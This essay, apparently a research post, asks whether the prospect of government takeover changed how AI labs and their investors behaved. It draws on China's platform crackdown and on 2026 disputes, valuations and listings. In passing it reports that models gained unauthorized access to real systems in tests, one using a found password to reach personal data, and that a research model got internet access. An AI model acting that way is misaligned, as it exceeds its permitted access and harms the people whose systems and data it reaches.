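China's campaign against its internet platforms resembles a soft takeover of AI more than the other cases do, because the state disciplined technology companies without taking their shares. It began in late 2020, after Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized financial regulators. The authorities then halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in 2021. KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports that Alibaba's official "rectification" lasted three years.

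Platform Papers' *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* reports on a study of the guidelines that compared 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent and other large platforms were active with 127 in which they were not, from 2020 to 2022. In the affected industries, the number of investments a month fell by about 23 percent and the number of new firms by about 17 percent, relative to the others. Most of the decline came from early-stage investors. The version in *Management Science*, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, concludes that guidelines meant to strengthen competition left these markets with fewer startups.

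The guidelines restrained large platforms, so the fall in new firms looks partly like a response to expectations. A founder who hoped to build the next Alibaba, or to sell a company to Alibaba, could now expect to gain less. Another, simpler explanation is that the platforms had been important investors in startups and invested less after the guidelines appeared. The pandemic and other Chinese measures against internet businesses also fell in this period, and they may have hurt the affected industries more than others.

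China's earlier Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016 and enforced from 2017, had a similar effect. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) found a sizeable negative effect on venture investment. Neither this law nor the platform guidelines involved seizing companies, which suggests that investors can react strongly to far milder measures.

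Leading firms don't necessarily reduce their effort when the number of startups falls. In the contest model, fewer competitors means lower total spending but higher spending by each firm. Fear of the state could have the same effect in AI if it discouraged new labs and left the existing ones in place. The Chinese studies count investments and new firms, so they can't show whether the leading platforms spent more.

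Some of the money went to areas the state favored. KrASIA describes growing investment in university laboratories working on advanced technology and in companies such as a car chipmaker. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* examines a budget reform that led local governments to replace subsidies with their own investments. Fewer firms started after the change, but the new ones were better and more inventive, and private investors put in more money alongside the state. The reform was separate from the platform crackdown, but the study shows that a more active state does not always drive private money away.

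Chinese AI labs were among the companies that benefited from official favor. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023, after the worst of the crackdown, so the treatment of Alibaba did not keep founders out of a field that Beijing wanted to develop. American labs may likewise expect better treatment than China gave its platforms if the government needs their models. That expectation would make fear of seizure less of a deterrent to investment and give labs more reason to become the one the government favors.

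The table lists the response in each case and the difference that most limits its use as a guide to AGI.

| Case | What owners feared | What they did | Main difference from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests, 1980–1985 | Losing the land or the timber | Cut more trees | The trees already exist, and cutting them needs little investment |
| Oil fields, 1957–1988 | Losing wells and reserves | Drilled less; pumped faster in a few countries | No rival could win the whole prize by finishing first |
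| Foreign oil companies, 2006–2007 | Losing control or licenses | Some left; others stayed with a smaller share | Oil cannot leave the country, but researchers can |
| German chemical firms after 1918 | Competition from firms using their patents | Patented more in the affected fields | The seizure was over, and they had kept their patents at home |
| American inventors, 1940–1960 | Secrecy orders | Small firms and firms without state contracts left the affected fields | Many could move to another technology |
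| Chinese internet startups, 2020–2022 | Smaller profits under stricter rules | Investors funded fewer startups, and fewer firms entered | The state wanted to restrain platforms, but it wants more powerful AI |

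## What have AI firms and investors done as intervention has become likelier?

In 2026 the US government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, labeled the company a security risk and restricted two of its models. Anthropic's valuation, as set by investors or by the company itself, rose from $380 billion in February to $1.4 trillion in November. The threat of state control did not drive investors away from the lab most exposed to it. It is harder to tell whether the threat changed how labs behaved, because Anthropic's very fast revenue growth and the rivals close behind it could also have influenced them.

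### The dispute with the Pentagon

On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the DPA. Rozenshtein explains that they disagreed about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, two uses Anthropic had ruled out since it entered the defense market. Amodei refused. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on February 27 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to *Mantic Monday*, a column that follows prediction markets, no American company had received that label before.

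The Pentagon had threatened both to make Anthropic hand over a vital product and to treat the company as a danger. These threats would affect a race differently, because only a company banned as a danger would lose the government's business to rivals. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Hegseth's first announcement was broad enough to destroy the company if enforced as written. The official notice that followed was much narrower, and he expected it to cause little disruption.

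Anthropic challenged the label in court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

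Until the case ends, labs can't know how much they would lose by refusing the military. If Anthropic wins, a lab can turn down the Pentagon's terms and lose little except the Pentagon's business. If Anthropic loses, officials will be able to punish refusal without using the DPA or paying compensation, and other labs will have more reason to agree early.

Thierer predicted that AI firms under state control would compete for officials' favor. Anthropic instead resisted when the state threatened it, although it was defending limits it had set before the dispute began. jhallard sees the dispute as the start of a longer struggle over the labs. If so, this one refusal is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under heavier pressure.

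### From June to December

On June 1 Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a public listing. Eleven days later the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market worldwide. Fortune (2026) described the order as a risk to the listing, which the company went ahead with anyway.

Also in June, Trump issued an executive order on voluntary government access to models before release and talked about the government taking equity stakes in AI companies. Each of these measures burdens a lab in a different way. A lab could sensibly ignore one, comply with another and bargain over the third, so there may be no single reaction to look for.

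In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

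This episode counts against the prediction that labs will hide dangerous capabilities from the state. Two labs reported such a capability, and a state agency then asked for more control over their research. If the labs conclude that their report led to the request, they may report less next time. But the agency requested this control rather than ordering it, and the labs replied together, which made it harder for either to win favor by giving in first.

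### Did Anthropic's value fall?

Anthropic had no listed shares when these interventions began, so its value was visible only when it raised money or when people bet on it.

| Date in 2026 | Value | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | Investors in a $30 billion funding round |
| Just before the Pentagon's label | About $550 billion | Traders betting on its value at listing |
| Just after the label | About $475 billion | The same traders |
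| A day or two later | About $550 billion | The same traders |
| Late May | $965 billion | Investors in a $65 billion funding round |
| November | $1.4 trillion | Target for the public listing |

The February figure comes from *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's safety commitments, and the late-May figure from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The traders used a contract on the website Ventuals that is meant to track what Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. *Mantic Monday*'s joke that an attack by one's own government is good for business, at least temporarily, goes further than its figures, which show only that the value returned to where it had been.

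The label lowered the contract's price by about 14 percent. If traders feared only a seizure without payment, a fall of that size would mean they thought a seizure had become 14 percentage points more likely. If they expected owners to receive 40 percent of the company's value, the increase would be 23 points. They probably worried more about lost customers, and whatever the worry was, it passed within days. By comparison, Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's valuation by about 4 percent after disappointing third-quarter revenue, though traders had partly expected that news.

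Revenue growth can explain most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation since May. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide for investors, puts the May valuation at 20.5 times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year, and the November target is 20.8 times that annual figure. Investors were therefore asked to pay about the same for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue before and after the June order, Trump's talk of stakes and the two court rulings.

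The comparison is rough. Revenue grew during the quarter, so the multiple was probably 17 or less by November, and slower growth alone would have lowered it. Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue rose by about 45 percent in the third quarter, after rising about 144 percent in the second. The June order came just before this slowdown and may have driven some customers away. Mowshowitz instead points to unpopular new models, problems with how Fable retains customers' data, and OpenAI's impressive Astra model.

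Valuations can also be high when investors seriously fear a takeover. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that the state will seize the company and pay them 40 percent of its value. That risk lowers the price by 12 percent, so a company worth $1.4 trillion with the risk would be worth about $1.6 trillion without it. Nobody could detect that difference in a valuation that moved by $435 billion between May and November.

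Betting odds are only indirect evidence. In early September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket saw a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Allmind, so they can't have thought that the June order had ruined the company. But they also put the chance of a listing by October 31 at 88.5 percent, and Anthropic didn't begin marketing its shares until November. Someone who expects a takeover in 2028 could also still bet on a high price in 2026.

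Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value for the first time in May. If exposure to the government reduced a lab's value, Anthropic should have lost ground to OpenAI after February. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, which may have hidden a smaller loss from the dispute.

Axios also expects most institutional investors to buy shares across the whole AI industry, which would give them little reason to care which lab wins. In the contest model's example, the winner's position is worth 100 and the loser's 20, so an investor who owned half of each lab would hold shares worth 60 whichever lab won. If the state seized the winner and paid 40 for it, the investor's holdings would be worth 30. Such investors would fear a seizure but gain nothing from a race between the labs. At Anthropic, though, the founders and a trust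 hold the deciding votes, so outside investors' preferences may have little effect on how fast it develops AI.

### Did the labs cut their spending?

Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, although a firm that expects to lose its winnings should buy less of it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Fortune's November report gives about $895 billion for all future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, $800 billion is about twelve years of Anthropic's revenue.

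These totals don't show when Anthropic signed the contracts, and anything it signed before February cannot be a response to the Pentagon's threat. Investment made after the threat is better evidence. Investors gave Anthropic $65 billion three months after the label, and by early June Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. These decisions came before the June order, but after the government had threatened to compel a lab and then tried to cut it off.

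Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion. The company is racing mainly by signing contracts to pay later, and what happens to those contracts depends on the form a takeover takes. If the state bought the whole company, it would normally take on the contracts too, so a lab that expected a buyout could sign them without much worry.

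A long ban on new releases would be far more dangerous. According to Mills, some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a missed payment could trigger defaults on other agreements. If Anthropic had to pay $800 billion in equal parts over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year. That is more than it earned at the third-quarter rate, so it would need to sell better models to more customers to afford the payments. The commitments suggest that Anthropic expects to keep selling frontier models, but they are weak evidence about whether it expects a seizure.

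Commitments this large might also help protect Anthropic from a government seizure, but an ordinary shortage of computing power is enough to explain them. Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated its computing needs in the past.

The company tells investors that it is moving fast because of competition. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this sees a large gap between winning and losing the race. The prospect of a takeover could have narrowed that gap considerably and still left the company plenty of reason to race.

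### Did they slow their releases?

There is also no clear sign that labs held models back because they feared government intervention. By October, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI had released Astra. The most visible interruptions came from officials, who stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and decided which customers could use a new OpenAI model in late June. Labs that obey such decisions are responding to existing control, so these delays are not evidence of how expecting a takeover affects their behavior.

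OpenAI also slowed down for reasons other than the prospect of government intervention. In August it announced a two-week pause of some training. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Fear of a takeover could also have contributed, since a lab that thinks an accident would bring one on has an extra reason to prevent accidents, but OpenAI's stated reason is sufficient without it.

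On February 24, the day Hegseth threatened Amodei, Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy that no longer included a commitment to pause development. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the commitment was replaced by nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Anthropic seems to have been thinking mainly about competitors, because it also recast some safeguards as measures that would keep risk low if the whole industry adopted them. The date is weak evidence that the company was trying to please the Pentagon or get ahead before a takeover, since a company is unlikely to rewrite such a policy in a day.

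### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. That section has nearly 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public.

Several of the warnings concern the government. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan adds that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

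Customers can behave this way even if no takeover happens. A bank that builds its software on one lab's model will worry about losing access, and may want a second supplier or the right to end its contract early. The prospect of state control could therefore reduce a lab's income well before officials acted. It could also help rivals that customers consider safer, which would widen the income gap between labs while reducing their total income.

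Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, while Porcaro thinks the company may have left out the risk that the government would seize control. Both could be right, because a general warning about nationalization might not cover Porcaro's scenario, in which the state takes only the two shares that carry control. The difference matters to buyers of ordinary shares, because the state would pay them if it nationalized the company but perhaps not if it took only those two shares.

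Risk factors are poor evidence of what managers expect. Companies include them partly to protect themselves from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned, and adding one takes almost no effort. A company that warns about nearly everything may mention nationalization without considering it likely.

The prospectus is more useful for testing whether labs will stop talking about danger. Sacks charged that their warnings invite nationalization, so a lab that agreed with him would presumably avoid them. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal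 information. A lab concerned mainly with giving officials no excuse to intervene would not have volunteered that its models had broken into real systems.

Securities law, however, punishes companies that hide important risks from investors, so Anthropic was not free to stay silent. Mowshowitz thinks it played the danger down considerably, mentioning extinction only briefly to look like a normal company. Mills calls the same pages the wildest risk factors in the history of public listings. They can look alarming compared with other companies' disclosures and still look restrained compared with the statements of Anthropic's own chief executive, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If the company did soften its language, it had an ordinary commercial reason, because it was trying to sell shares.

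### Is the rush to list a way of cashing out?

Owners who fear a seizure may want to sell before it happens, and a public listing would give them buyers. Anthropic's timing fits this account, since it filed its draft papers three months after the Pentagon's label. But Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cites analysts who offered a simpler motive. They said there might not be enough investor demand for two huge AI listings at once, so the first lab to list could gain a decisive advantage over the second.

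Companies that hadn't quarreled with the government, as Anthropic had, were also going public. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI, listed at $1.765 trillion, according to Allmind. Axios wrote in June that three American companies might list at more than $1 trillion during the year, something no company had ever done on a US exchange. The whole industry needed money for computing power, and stock market investors were willing to supply it.

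Who is selling shares would be better evidence. If a company sells new shares, the money pays for chips and research, and the race continues with more funding. If founders and early investors sell their own shares as soon as the rules allow, they may be protecting themselves, though they may also want cash for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house. It would be more suggestive if executives who deal with Washington sold heavily while their engineers kept their shares.

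A listing could also make a takeover less attractive to politicians. Once pension funds and ordinary savers own shares in a lab, a seizure without full payment would hurt many more voters. Any listing brings this benefit, so a lab's decision to list doesn't show that its owners sought it.

### Why would OpenAI offer the government 5 percent?

OpenAI took a more conciliatory approach than Anthropic. It reportedly wanted all AI companies to give the US government a stake, and Altman suggested 5 percent. The proposal could be meant to protect against the government taking more, to win officials' favor or to share the gains from AI with the public.

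Giving up a 5 percent stake makes sense as insurance only for a company that takes the threat of seizure fairly seriously. If a seizure would leave owners with nothing, giving up 5 percent to prevent it is worthwhile only when the chance of seizure is above 5 percent. If the state would pay owners 40 percent of the company's value, the chance has to be above about 8 percent. If the threat is instead that the government takes a 50 percent stake, like the one Senator Sanders proposes, the chance has to be above 10 percent. The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because a small stake wouldn't remove these dangers completely.

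Altman thought in March that nationalization was not very likely, which is compatible with a 10 percent chance, while Karp sounded far more certain that it was coming. Both have reasons to choose their words for effect. Altman's sympathy for the idea of a government AGI project also makes it harder to treat his offer purely as a defense.

If OpenAI mainly wanted to become the government's preferred lab, it would have done better to offer a stake on its own. A rule for every company gives it no obvious lead, although Altman might earn some goodwill by proposing the idea. Because the stake is a percentage, it would cost the most valuable lab the most money, which in May would have meant Anthropic giving up shares worth about $48 billion. But every lab's owners would lose the same fraction, so OpenAI would gain little over Anthropic.

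A 5 percent stake in Anthropic would be worth $70 billion at the company's target valuation, or about $200 for each American. That stake is small compared with the half of each company that Sanders wants, and it would help the public only if the government used the shares for that purpose.

The terms of the offer would help distinguish these motives. A company protecting itself against a larger government stake would ask for a law or contract that barred the state from taking more, or guaranteed full payment if it did. A company seeking favor would attach requests for contracts, permits or lighter regulation, and would go ahead even if other labs refused. If OpenAI cared most about public benefit, it should be willing to put the shares in an independent fund that pays citizens and that officials can't use to influence the company. It should also keep the offer open after any threat of a larger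 stake had passed.

Insurance looks like the best explanation so far, because a 5 percent government stake in every lab would answer the demand for public ownership with a tenth of the share Sanders named. The evidence is thin, and Altman may have more than one motive. The stakes might also fail as insurance, because owning part of every lab would give the government more ways to seek control, as its use of the U.S. Steel stake suggests.
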